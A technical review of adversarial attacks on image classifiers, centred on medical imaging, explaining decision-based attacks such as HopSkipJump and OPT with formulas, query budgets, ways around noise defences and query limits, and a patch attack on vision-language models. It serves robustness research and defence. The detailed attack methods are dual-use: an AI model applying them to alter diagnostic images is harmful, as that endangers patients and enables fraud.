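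Dermatologists take an irregular or notched border on a skin lesion as a sign of melanoma, and both stAdv and ADef mainly alter edges. A smooth deformation could even out a notch and remove part of the evidence. A biopsy label stays true of the patient however the photograph is altered, but it may no longer match what a competent doctor would read from the picture. This distinction hardly matters to someone committing fraud, but if a dermatologist would also call the altered lesion benign, the image is not evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

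Resampling can also erase very small findings. A bright pixel with a value of 200 on a background of 100 drops to 150 when the sampling point lies halfway between it and its neighbour. Tiny haemorrhages in a retinal photograph may be only a few pixels across after the software shrinks the image, and a half-pixel shift can remove much of the contrast from the smallest ones.

A flow field can remove the signs of a disease from an image. *Interpretation of Disease Evidence for Medical Images Using Adversarial Deformation Fields* (2020) uses the same sampling rule as stAdv to do this deliberately. A network learns to produce a flow field that makes an image of a diseased patient look healthy while leaving the rest of the anatomy alone, so that researchers can see which structures showed evidence of disease. Xiao and colleagues wanted to change the classifier's answer while keeping that evidence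 intact, but stAdv's objective contains only the classifier's margin and a smoothness penalty, neither of which refers to the disease.

Pixel attacks may also be weakest on geometric abnormalities, for which spatial attacks are hardest to interpret. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* reports that, in a 2019 study by Kovalev and Voynov, stronger PGD perturbations generally succeeded more often, except when the abnormality was geometric, such as rotation of the aorta on an X-ray. Deforming the image would be the natural way to attack such a classifier, but it would also be the alteration most likely to change the image's correct label.

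Checking the label is even harder when the original label is uncertain. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues argue that earlier studies overlooked peculiarities of medical diagnosis such as disagreement between the experts who label the images. If two radiologists already disagree about a heart with a ratio of 0.49, a third reading after the attack can't show that the deformation changed the diagnosis. For hearts, a tester could measure the ratio before and after the attack and leave out every image that crosses 0.5. But no single measurement determines the label for skin lesions and most other findings, so dermatologists or radiologists would have to read both versions without knowing which one was altered.

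## How decision-based attacks work

A decision-based attacker sees only the classifier's predicted labels, and so learns almost nothing from small changes to the original image. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the image can change the label. The main decision-based attacks therefore find the boundary first, then search along it for the point closest to the original image.

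### Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that already has the wrong label, however different it looks from the original. For an untargeted attack, the attacker generates images of random noise until the classifier gives one a label other than the original image's. For a targeted attack, the attacker starts from any real image with the target label. Someone who wants a diseased X-ray labelled "healthy" can start from a healthy patient's X-ray.

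Each step then starts with a random sideways move, which changes every pixel a little but keeps the image at the same distance from the original. Next, the attacker moves the image slightly straight towards the original. If the new image still has the wrong label, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another random move from the previous image.

The attack adjusts the lengths of its sideways and inward moves as it runs. Next to a flat boundary, about half of all random sideways moves should stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over the length of the move, so the attack shortens the move. If half or more do, the attack lengthens it. The attack shortens the inward move when it fails too often, and ends when that move's length has shrunk almost to zero.

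This takes a very large number of queries. If every accepted step brought the image 1% closer to the original, about 230 steps would cut the distance to a tenth, but the steps become much smaller near the end, and many attempts fail. On a ResNet-50 that classifies everyday photographs, the attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image. The Carlini and Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool needed 44 passes in all. Brendel and colleagues point out that far fewer queries are enough if the attacker only wants a change that people can't see.

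On Brendel and colleagues' three networks for photographs, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than the Carlini and Wagner attack but larger ones than DeepFool. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, dispute the comparison with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which they say used a single value of $c$ for that attack. When they searched for $c$ separately for each image, its average L2 distance on a ResNet-50 was 1.94, against 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries. Brendel and colleagues allowed about five times as many queries, so this result doesn't show which attack would find smaller changes with unlimited queries.

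The attacker can define success as any condition they can check from the classifier's output. For a chest X-ray classifier that reports several diseases, success could mean that an effusion no longer appears in the report. The attacker doesn't need to know the probability threshold for effusions, because the classifier applies it before reporting its findings.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, which identify brands and celebrities, using only the name each model ranked first. The attack worked, but most images needed a mean squared change of between 0.001 and 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. This is roughly 8 to 25 grey levels per pixel, and it left slightly visible noise in some images. On the networks they ran themselves, the typical change was a fraction of one level.

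### OPT: searching over directions

Cheng and colleagues' attack, OPT, turns the problem into one that an optimiser can handle. Instead of searching for an image, it searches for a direction. For each direction $v$ away from the original image $x$, it measures how far one has to go before the label changes:

$$D(v) = \min\{\lambda > 0 : f(x + \lambda v / \|v\|_2) \neq y\}$$

Although the label changes abruptly, the distance from the original image to the decision boundary usually changes smoothly as the attacker changes the search direction. The attacker can therefore reduce this distance gradually.

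OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the original image. In the four-pixel classifier from earlier, the first pixel counts ten times as much as each of the others. Raising all four pixels equally reaches the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.154, raising only the first reaches it at 0.100, and the best direction, (10, 1, 1, 1), reaches it at 0.099. Raising only the last pixel never changes the label, because it would have to rise by 1 and, starting at mid-grey, it can rise by only 0.5.

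To measure $D(v)$, the attacker moves outwards in steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. To improve the direction, the attacker adds a small random vector $u$, scaled by $\beta$, and measures the distance again:

$$\frac{D(v + \beta u) - D(v)}{\beta}\, u$$

If the distance has grown, this vector points along $u$, and the attacker moves the other way. Cheng and colleagues average 20 such estimates per step. Measuring each distance takes several queries because it requires its own search for the boundary.

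On ResNet-50, OPT reached an average distance of 3.11 after about 237,000 queries, somewhat better than the Boundary Attack's 3.77 after 261,000. *Sign-OPT* (2019) uses far fewer queries per comparison because it checks only whether the distance grows or shrinks, not by how much. The attacker can do this with one query by going the old distance in the new direction and checking whether the label is already wrong.

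### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every rejected image, although each rejection shows which side of the boundary that image was on. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the classifier's answers from both sides of the boundary to estimate its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Each round of the attack has three stages.

The first is a binary search. The attacker starts with the original image, which the classifier labels correctly, and another image that it labels wrongly, then queries the label of the image halfway between them. If that label is wrong, the halfway image replaces the wrongly labelled end of the interval. Otherwise, it replaces the correctly labelled end. For L2 distance, the search stops when the interval has shrunk to $d^{-3/2}$ of its starting length, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224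 pixels has 150,528 values, so the search takes 26 queries.

The second stage estimates the normal at the boundary image $x^t$. The attacker draws $B$ random directions $u_b$, each of length 1, and queries the image a short distance $h$ along each of them. Let $\phi_b$ be +1 if the label there is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is the signed average

$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b$$

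HopSkipJump keeps each direction that leads to the wrong label and reverses each one that leads back to the right label. The binary search never stops exactly on the boundary, so one sign of $\phi_b$ is usually more common than the other. To correct for this, the attack subtracts the average sign from each $\phi_b$ before combining the directions, and divides by $B - 1$ instead of $B$.

The third stage moves the image a distance $\xi_t$ along the estimated normal, into the region with the wrong label. In round $t$, the attack first tries

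$$\xi_t = \frac{\|x^t - x\|_2}{\sqrt{t}}$$

and halves this until the new image has the wrong label. The next binary search then brings the image straight back towards the original, to a new point on the boundary. The attack also has an L-infinity version, which keeps only the sign of each entry of the estimated normal, as FGSM does with the gradient.

### A worked estimate

Suppose an image has only two values and the classifier mislabels images to the right of a vertical boundary, so the true normal is (1, 0). The attacker sends four probes of length 1.

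| Probe angle | Direction | Sign | Signed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | + | (0.87, 0.50) |
| 100° | (−0.17, 0.98) | − | (0.17, −0.98) |
| 200° | (−0.94, −0.34) | − | (0.94, 0.34) |
| 290° | (0.34, −0.94) | + | (0.34, −0.94) |

The last column averages about (0.58, −0.27), which is 25 degrees off the true normal. Two signs are positive and two are negative, so subtracting the average sign changes nothing here.

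An estimate this rough is still useful. If the original image is at (0, 0), the boundary is a vertical line one unit to its right, and the current image is at (1, 1), the two images are 1.41 apart. In the first round, a step of the same length along the estimated normal leads to (2.28, 0.40). Moving straight back towards the original then reaches the boundary at (1, 0.18), which reduces the distance to 1.02. The exact normal would have given 1.08, so the error happened to help here. An error of 25 degrees in the other direction would have given 1.22, still less than 1.41.

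### Why large images need more probes

Each probe adds a part that points along the normal and a part that points sideways. The parts along the normal add up, while the sideways parts are random and largely cancel out as the number of probes grows. A larger image has many more sideways directions, so the same number of probes leaves more error.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for how good the estimate is. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image and the probes start exactly on the boundary, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal after $n$ probes is

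$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\pi (d-1)}{2n}}}$$

A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means that it points sideways. For four probes in two dimensions, the formula gives 0.85, or 32 degrees, so the 25 degrees in the example is a fairly typical error. For real images it gives these values:

| Image | Values | Cosine after 100 probes | Probes needed for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.27 | 410 |
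| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.14 | 1,600 |
| 224 × 224, grey | 50,176 | 0.036 | 26,000 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.021 | 79,000 |
| 1,024 × 1,024, grey | 1,048,576 | 0.008 | 549,000 |

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of probes needed for the same accuracy. HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in the first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. On large images, it relies on many rounds of small improvements instead of using enough probes to reach a cosine of 0.5.

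### HopSkipJump's distances and query counts

Chen and colleagues compared the three attacks on 100 photographs with a ResNet-50. These are the median L2 distances:

| Queries | Goal | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Any wrong label | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | Any wrong label | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | Any wrong label | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | Chosen label | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
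| 5,000 | Chosen label | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | Chosen label | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump completes only about five rounds in 1,000 queries. In an untargeted attack, those queries reduce the typical change to about 6 grey levels per pixel, and 20,000 queries reduce it to about half a level. A targeted attack is much harder, and its distance from the original image after 20,000 queries is still larger than the untargeted attack's after 1,000.

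HopSkipJump had the smallest distance in every row, but the order of OPT and the Boundary Attack depends on the test. Cheng and colleagues found OPT more efficient on a ResNet-50, but here the Boundary Attack had the smaller distance after 20,000 queries. Its median of 2.71 is also lower than the average of 5.98 that Cheng and colleagues measured after 123,000 queries. A few difficult images can raise an average without affecting a median, and the starting images may have differed, so distances from different papers are not directly comparable.

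Chen and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump matches the Carlini and Wagner attack on these photographs after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. However, HopSkipJump was untargeted in that comparison, while the Carlini and Wagner attack was targeted, which is harder. On small colour photographs, where both attacks were targeted, HopSkipJump matched the Carlini and Wagner attack after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

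### Why hidden gradients don't help

Defensive distillation hides the gradient but leaves a decision boundary close to the original image. A decision-based attack can still find that boundary because it never computes the network's gradient. Brendel and colleagues confirmed this on distilled networks where FGSM failed completely. On handwritten digits, distillation raised the median squared distance only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On small colour photographs, the squared distance more than doubled, so the distance itself became about 1.5 times as large, but the changes to the images were still tiny.

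HopSkipJump gave a similar result on distilled digit classifiers. It changed the label on 86% of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 using 1,000 queries, and on 99% using 50,000. Against a network adversarially trained with PGD, it succeeded on only 11% of images within the same distance, even with 50,000 queries. A decision-based attack can therefore help show whether a network that withstands PGD is robust or only masking its gradients.

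These attacks also work on models with no gradient. Cheng and colleagues used OPT against gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify inputs with a long series of yes-or-no tests. OPT used about 32,000 queries per image to change the labels of handwritten digits, and the altered images were at an average distance of 0.55 from the originals.

### Random answers

Some classifiers give different answers for the same image, for example because a defence adds random noise or crops the image randomly. One wrong answer early in a binary search puts the search permanently in the wrong half of the interval. If the search takes 26 queries and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all the answers are right only about a quarter of the time. Wrong answers affect the estimate of the normal much less, because it averages over many answers. Flipping 5% of the signs raises the number of probes needed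 by only about 23%, according to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula.

Their attack, PopSkipJump, replaces the binary search with a search that allows for errors in the answers. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. It uses the answers so far to estimate which positions and shapes of the curve are likely, then queries the point where another answer would be most informative. The search stops when another query would save less than one probe in the next stage. The attack also uses the fitted curve to estimate how noisy the answers are and chooses the number of probes accordingly.

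On handwritten digits with randomly flipped labels, the median distances, divided by the square root of the number of pixels, were as follows:

| Flipped labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Repeating each query three times and taking the majority answer used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still did worse when labels were noisy. PopSkipJump also worked about as well against networks with random noise, random cropping or randomly disabled units as HopSkipJump did against the same networks without these defences. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that such defences add almost no robustness.

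Random answers still increase the number of queries the attack needs, and at high noise levels it could need a million per image. The reported distances are also somewhat optimistic because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the model's hidden probabilities to move each result exactly onto the boundary before measuring it. An attacker can't do that, and an image on the boundary of a random two-class classifier would still get the right label half the time. All their tests used digits or small photographs, which take far fewer queries to attack than a scan.

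### Rounding

HopSkipJump's probes are very small. Their length is the current distance divided by $d$, so at a distance of 10 from a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a probe changes each value by thousands of times less than one grey level. If the attacker has to submit an ordinary image file, rounding removes this change from nearly every value. The binary search would then tend to end where one value is on the edge between two grey levels and the way it rounds determines the label. The probes would show how that value affects the label but very little about the other values.

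Chen and colleagues tested rounding to two grey levels, though not to 256. They attacked a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that first turned every pixel of a handwritten digit black or white. With the cut-off at mid-grey, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. So coarse rounding didn't stop HopSkipJump, at least on images with only 784 pixels.

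Longer probes would avoid the rounding problem only while the attack is still far from the original image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump worked about equally well on non-random networks with probes up to as long as the current distance from that image. At a distance of 10, probes of that length would change each value by 6 or 7 grey levels and survive rounding. At the median distance that HopSkipJump reached after 20,000 queries, they would change each value by only about half a level, so rounding would interfere again.

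### Query limits

The operator of a classifier can also limit how many images each user may submit. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 25,000 queries take 14 minutes and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take 11 hours. A stricter limit would help more, as would software that flags large numbers of near-identical images. Neither would restrict an attacker who has a private copy of the classifier, because they can query it freely even if they can't read its weights.

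Chen and colleagues also suggest having the classifier answer "unknown" when its confidence is low, which would keep attackers away from the boundary between two diagnoses. An attacker who wants the answer "benign" could still treat "unknown" as a failure and follow the edge of the "benign" region instead. The image would have to change more, but the method would be the same.

### What probabilities would add

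A score-based attacker can start at the original image without first finding the boundary, because the scores change a little even when the label doesn't. Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient from those changes. Square Attack instead adds random coloured squares and keeps those that narrow the true class's lead, as Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) explain in *Back in Black*. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that each query gives a score-based attacker far more information than a decision-based one. But a distilled network's probabilities may round to 1 everywhere near an image, which leaves a score-based attacker no change to follow, a problem that attackers who use only labels avoid.

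### Later attacks with fewer queries

Mahmood and Rathbun list seven new decision-based attacks from 2019 to early 2021, one of which, SurFree, can succeed with 500 queries or fewer. One way to save queries is to search fewer directions. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, which is designed for fewer than 1,000 queries, searches only patterns that a short list of numbers can describe. If 784 numbers describe a pattern that covers the whole image, the attacker estimates 784 values instead of 150,528. This works only if some pattern of that kind fools the classifier with a small enough change to the image.

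*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions at the same approximate distance instead of measuring the distance to the boundary along each. If the classifier mislabels only one of the two resulting images, the boundary is closer in that image's direction. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) takes its directions partly from the gradients of a substitute model, so it depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target.

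*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides decision-based attacks into those that estimate the normal, like HopSkipJump, and those that search over directions, like OPT. The first group also includes Bounce, which estimates the normal from random samples as HopSkipJump does, and TtBA, which combines the estimated normal with the current direction and uses the boundary's curvature to escape poor solutions. The paper notes that attacks of this type still typically need many queries.

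### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in free text, so it has no fixed list of labels. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures success by the answer's meaning instead. Its attack, HardPatch, uses a separate text model to score how similar two answers are. An untargeted attack succeeds if the new answer's similarity to the original is below 0.6. A targeted attack succeeds if the new answer's similarity to a chosen text, such as "Unknown", is above 0.8.

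HardPatch divides the image into 49 squares, blanks out each in turn and ranks them by how much the answer changes. It replaces the most sensitive square with random noise, tries 200 small variations of that noise, and averages the ones that move the answer in the desired direction. After 100 such steps it moves on to the next square if necessary, up to four in total. The averaging resembles HopSkipJump's, but the attack doesn't have to stay at a boundary, because the wording of a free-text answer can shift gradually and so gives an attacker more information than a diagnostic label.

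Ai and colleagues report a success rate of 81% with 150 queries, compared with 69% with 300 queries when the noise covers the whole image. The figure of 150 queries doesn't fit their settings, since ranking the squares takes 49 queries and a single step takes another 200. A full run on one square would take about 20,000 queries. The average similarity scores on two commercial models were 0.759 for GPT-4v and 0.772 for Claude-3.5. If these scores measure similarity to the chosen text, as in their main targeted tests, both averages are below the threshold for success. Both models are several generations old, and the test images showed everyday scenes rather than medical scans.

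## Decision-based attacks on diagnostic classifiers

In medical papers, "decision-based attack" can refer to methods much simpler than a search along the decision boundary. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) uses the term for blurring an X-ray, lowering its contrast or adding random noise until the predicted label changes. Like HopSkipJump, these attacks need only the label, but they do not search for a better direction. They roughly correspond to measuring OPT's distance to the boundary only once.

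### Blur, contrast and noise on chest X-rays

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained two large networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, to tell X-rays showing any of 14 diseases from X-rays with no finding. They attacked 200 test images, 93 with disease and 107 without, using ten attacks from the Foolbox library. Five used gradients: FGSM, PGD, BIM, DeepFool and L-BFGS. The two score-based attacks were local search, which looks for the pixels that most affect the network's score and changes them, and an attack that changes a single pixel. They also tested each network on the images made to fool the other. The table gives the accuracy of the two original networks.

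| Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2, attacked directly | NASNet-Large, attacked directly | Inception-ResNet-v2, transferred images | NASNet-Large, transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Five gradient attacks | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.43–0.46 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Contrast reduction | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
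| Local search | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Single pixel | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Blur reduced Inception-ResNet-v2 from about 140 correct answers out of 200 to about 8, and contrast reduction did almost as much damage to that network. The paper's text is therefore wrong to describe the decision-based and score-based attacks as "almost unsuccessful in fooling the models". That description is accurate for the single-pixel attack on both networks and for local search on one of them.

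The sentence may reflect a stricter definition of success, since the paper's conclusion ranks attacks by whether they fool both people and the network. Gradient attacks did much better by that standard. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that most images altered by blur, contrast reduction, noise or local search were easy to spot with the naked eye. But visible changes don't always raise suspicion. X-rays are sometimes blurred because the patient moved, so a radiologist might ask for another image without suspecting an attack.

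Like a deformation, strong blur can remove the evidence of disease, such as a small nodule or a fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung. The paper doesn't report how much blur each image needed, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

Both networks were also fairly weak before any attack, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.77. A weak classifier probably has many images close to its decision boundary, where a mild blur is enough to change the label. A better classifier might be more robust under the same test.

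Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also replaced the networks' max pooling with average pooling. Both shrink the image inside the network by summarising small blocks of values, but max pooling keeps the largest value in each block, while average pooling takes the mean. They expected the change to help against attacks on one or a few pixels, but it was not a dependable defence. Under local search, NASNet-Large's accuracy rose from 0.32 to 0.72, the same as without an attack. Inception-ResNet-v2 gained nothing under local search, and its accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 0.32 to 0.14.

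### Boundary searches on CT, X-ray and pathology images

In *Research on Adversarial Attacks and Enhancing Defense Capabilities*, a doctoral thesis from Hiroshima University, Li (2024) ran the OPT and HopSkipJump attacks on medical classifiers. Li fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 for each of three two-class tasks: detecting COVID-19 on chest CT, pneumonia on chest X-rays, and malignant tumours in microscope images of breast tissue. All images were 224 by 224 pixels.

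The thesis also proposes a variant of HopSkipJump called GBBA (gradient based black box attack). It changes only how the attack uses the estimated normal $\hat{n}$. If $\hat{n}$ points partly back towards the original image $x$, GBBA removes that part:

$$\hat{n}' = \hat{n} - \frac{\hat{n} \cdot (x^t - x)}{\|x^t - x\|_2^2}\,(x^t - x) \quad \text{if} \quad \hat{n} \cdot (x^t - x) < 0$$

This is sound because, at $x^t$, moving towards the original image restores the correct label, so the true normal can't point that way. Any part of the estimate that does must be an error.

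The table gives the mean and median L2 distance from the original image after each number of queries.

| Images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | OPT | 34.00 / 31.26 | 28.43 / 23.91 | 18.55 / 13.43 |
| CT | HopSkipJump | 32.56 / 26.65 | 20.68 / 12.69 | 12.16 / 6.33 |
| CT | GBBA | 29.11 / 20.11 | 13.84 / 7.04 | 4.56 / 2.33 |
| Chest X-ray | OPT | 39.27 / 38.84 | 36.13 / 35.84 | 26.81 / 27.37 |
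| Chest X-ray | HopSkipJump | 32.81 / 32.59 | 14.44 / 13.96 | 4.03 / 3.89 |
| Chest X-ray | GBBA | 29.35 / 29.55 | 11.05 / 10.39 | 2.23 / 2.22 |
| Breast tissue | OPT | 25.28 / 23.64 | 19.13 / 16.66 | 11.62 / 9.28 |
| Breast tissue | HopSkipJump | 19.49 / 15.71 | 10.02 / 8.07 | 5.58 / 4.45 |
| Breast tissue | GBBA | 15.78 / 12.13 | 6.91 / 5.18 | 2.92 / 2.28 |

The chapters on these attacks don't state the pixel scale, but their pictures suggest that it is much more likely to be 0 to 1 than 0 to 255. GBBA's X-rays show obvious noise after 1,000 queries. A distance of 29.55 means an average change of about 19 grey levels per value if pixels run from 0 to 1, but less than a tenth of a level, which would be invisible, if they run from 0 to 255.

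On that scale, HopSkipJump's median change after 20,000 queries was between 3.89 and 6.33 in Li's tests. On everyday photographs, Chen and colleagues reported medians of 0.84 for causing any wrong label and 10.95 for causing a chosen one. Li's medians fall between those two figures, as expected on two-class tasks. They don't support the idea that medical classifiers are unusually easy to fool, although the networks differ too much for a firm comparison.

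On CT, the mean size of HopSkipJump's changes after 20,000 queries was almost twice the median, so some scans still needed a very large change. On X-rays, the mean and median were nearly equal. An attacker who wants to alter a particular CT scan therefore can't rely on the median to estimate how many queries it will take.

GBBA had the smallest distance in every comparison, but its lead is hard to explain. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. GBBA removes an estimation error of about that size, which should barely change the attack's next step. Yet its mean distance on CT was 4.56, compared with 12.16 for HopSkipJump. Another difference between the two runs, such as the starting images or the implementation, may account for much of the gap.

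Someone else would need to repeat the comparison to settle this. Li's list of publications includes two 2023 journal papers on attacks against CT and breast cancer classifiers, but no title on the list mentions GBBA or decision-based attacks. The results for OPT and HopSkipJump are better supported, because both are established attacks and HopSkipJump also beat OPT in Chen and colleagues' tests.

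### Adding noise to the classifier's answers

Li also tested two defences that make the classifier's answers random. Random noise defence, which Li took from earlier work, adds Gaussian noise to every image before the classifier sees it. Li's own version, double noise defence, also adds noise to the classifier's output. These are GBBA's mean distances after 20,000 queries:

| Defence | CT | Chest X-ray | Breast tissue |
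|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.56 | 2.23 | 2.92 |
| Noise on the image | 21.95 | 29.27 | 18.70 |
| Noise on image and output | 33.83 | 38.98 | 29.01 |

With both kinds of noise, GBBA made almost no progress on X-rays. Its mean distance was 39.83 after 1,000 queries and 38.98 after 20,000.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GBBA keeps the binary search that makes HopSkipJump vulnerable to random outputs. Li didn't test an attack designed for such outputs, like PopSkipJump, so the defence remains untested against an attacker who knows about it.

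The chapter also measures only distances, not how often the defended classifier gives the right diagnosis. Noise on the output can change the diagnosis for a borderline patient, so submitting the same scan twice could produce two different results. A hospital would need to know how often that happens before using such a defence.

### Attacks that read the classifier's scores

Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, used the classifier's probabilities to build a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the label of many images. The perturbation starts at zero. At each of up to 5,000 steps, the attack picks a random smooth pattern of light and dark, tries adding and subtracting a little of it, and keeps the result if the classifier's total confidence in its original answers goes down.

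They limited the size of the perturbation to 4% of an average image's size for skin photographs and chest X-rays, and to 8% for retinal OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They then tested it on images that the attack had not used. These are the shares of images whose predicted label changed, using the distance measure that generally worked better for each type of image:

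| Network | Skin (L2) | Retinal OCT (L-infinity) | Chest X-ray (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78.8% | 44.9% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.9% | 69.3% | 51.5% |
| VGG16 | 76.6% | 75.1% | 50.0% |

Random patterns of the same size changed at most 14% of labels. The X-ray results level off near 50% because half the test images were healthy and the perturbation made the networks classify nearly every image as pneumonia. It caused false positives but very few false negatives.

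Attacks aimed at a chosen label showed the same imbalance. When the target was pneumonia, every network gave that label to at least 91.8% of X-rays. When the target was "normal", VGG16 gave that label to 97.4% of X-rays, but ResNet-50 did so for only 53.8%, compared with 57.6% under a random pattern. On retinal scans, no network gave the "normal" label noticeably more often than under a random pattern.

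Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changed only one to three pixels per image. Their attack keeps 100 candidate changes, each a list of pixel positions and new values. It makes new candidates by combining existing ones, and replaces an old candidate if the new one moves the classifier's confidence further in the direction the attacker wants. The attack runs for at most 100 rounds, so it needs up to about 10,000 queries per image.

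On a ResNet-50 that separated normal X-rays from pneumonia, the attack made the classifier label normal images as pneumonia more often as the number of altered pixels increased. Even with three altered pixels, it failed to make the classifier label pneumonia images as normal. The classifier's strong bias towards pneumonia probably explains part of this difference, since it recognised every pneumonia image in the test set but only 65% of the normal ones.

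The result still conflicts with that of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, whose single-pixel attack didn't change the label of any of their 200 X-rays. They blamed the lack of colour, since an attacker can change three values in a colour pixel but only one in a grey pixel. But they tested no colour images, and Tsai and colleagues changed the labels of grey X-rays with a single pixel. Colour may make the attack easier, but its absence can't fully explain the failure. The studies also used different networks, and some may have searched more thoroughly than others.

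The threat depends partly on the direction of the error. Tsai and colleagues interviewed a chest doctor who worried only about images whose classification changes from diseased to normal, because further tests would usually correct a false alarm. That is reasonable for patient safety, but the dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' fraud scenario wants a false alarm, and false alarms were the easier error to cause in most of these tests.

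Tsai and colleagues' multi-label classifier was an exception, because it was easier to make diseased images pass as normal. It labeled an image normal whenever the probability of every disease was below 50%. If an image showed only one disease, the attack therefore had to lower only that disease's probability, without raising another.

### Sending thousands of queries to a clinical system

In all of these experiments, the researchers ran the classifier themselves and could query it as often as they liked. A patient usually can't query it at all, because hospital staff take the image and send it to the software. The people most likely to be able to query it are those who already submit images, such as clinic staff, or those who can test the product, such as a vendor's employee or a customer with a trial account.

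An attacker would have trouble hiding 20,000 queries. If a hospital's software reads 300 chest X-rays a day, an attack on one image would equal about 67 days of normal work, and the submitted images would be nearly identical. If the software requires a patient record for each image, the attacker would also have to create or reuse records thousands of times. Li recommends limiting the number of queries within a set period, which would prolong the attack.

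The software is easier to attack when a clinic runs it on its own computer. If each answer takes one second, 20,000 queries take less than six hours, and the vendor may never see them. The attacker may also be able to copy the model file, and a white-box attack would then take much less work.

Koga and Takemoto argue that the number of queries matters less for a universal perturbation, because the attacker has to generate it only once. But each of their 5,000 rounds queried the classifier once or twice for each of 200 X-rays or 1,000 skin photographs, for a total of one to two million queries for X-rays and five to ten million for skin photographs. At 20,000 queries per image, attacking each skin photograph separately would take fewer queries in total until the attacker had altered at least 250 of them. The universal attack also needs the classifier's probabilities. Koga and Takemoto expect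 medical software to show these, because confidence helps a doctor decide whether to trust an answer.

Attacks are also harder because the software shrinks images before passing them to the classifier. A digital X-ray often has more than 2,000 pixels on each side. An attacker who changes those pixels independently has to search a much larger space, and shrinking averages away most of the fine noise. Designing the change at the classifier's resolution and then enlarging it works better, but the attacker may not know that resolution or the method of shrinking.

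Scanners usually store more than 256 grey levels, which helps preserve the tiny changes HopSkipJump uses to probe a classifier. That advantage disappears if the software converts the image to 256 levels before classification, and lossy compression can also remove faint changes. Li's attacks used images that were already 224 by 224 pixels, so they don't show how many queries an attack on full-size hospital files would need.

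The benefit of a successful attack may also be small. The doctor Tsai and colleagues interviewed pointed out that clinicians look at several images of a patient along with the medical records, so one altered image may have little effect. This applies less to an insurer's automatic check, because a doctor may never look at the image.

### Transfer attacks on medical vision-language models

An attacker who builds the image on a substitute model avoids most of these problems. In Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' tests, gradient attacks built on one network lowered the other network's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points without querying the target. Direct attacks do far more damage, but the attacker can prepare several versions of the image and check each with one query. The main difficulty is training or downloading a suitable substitute.

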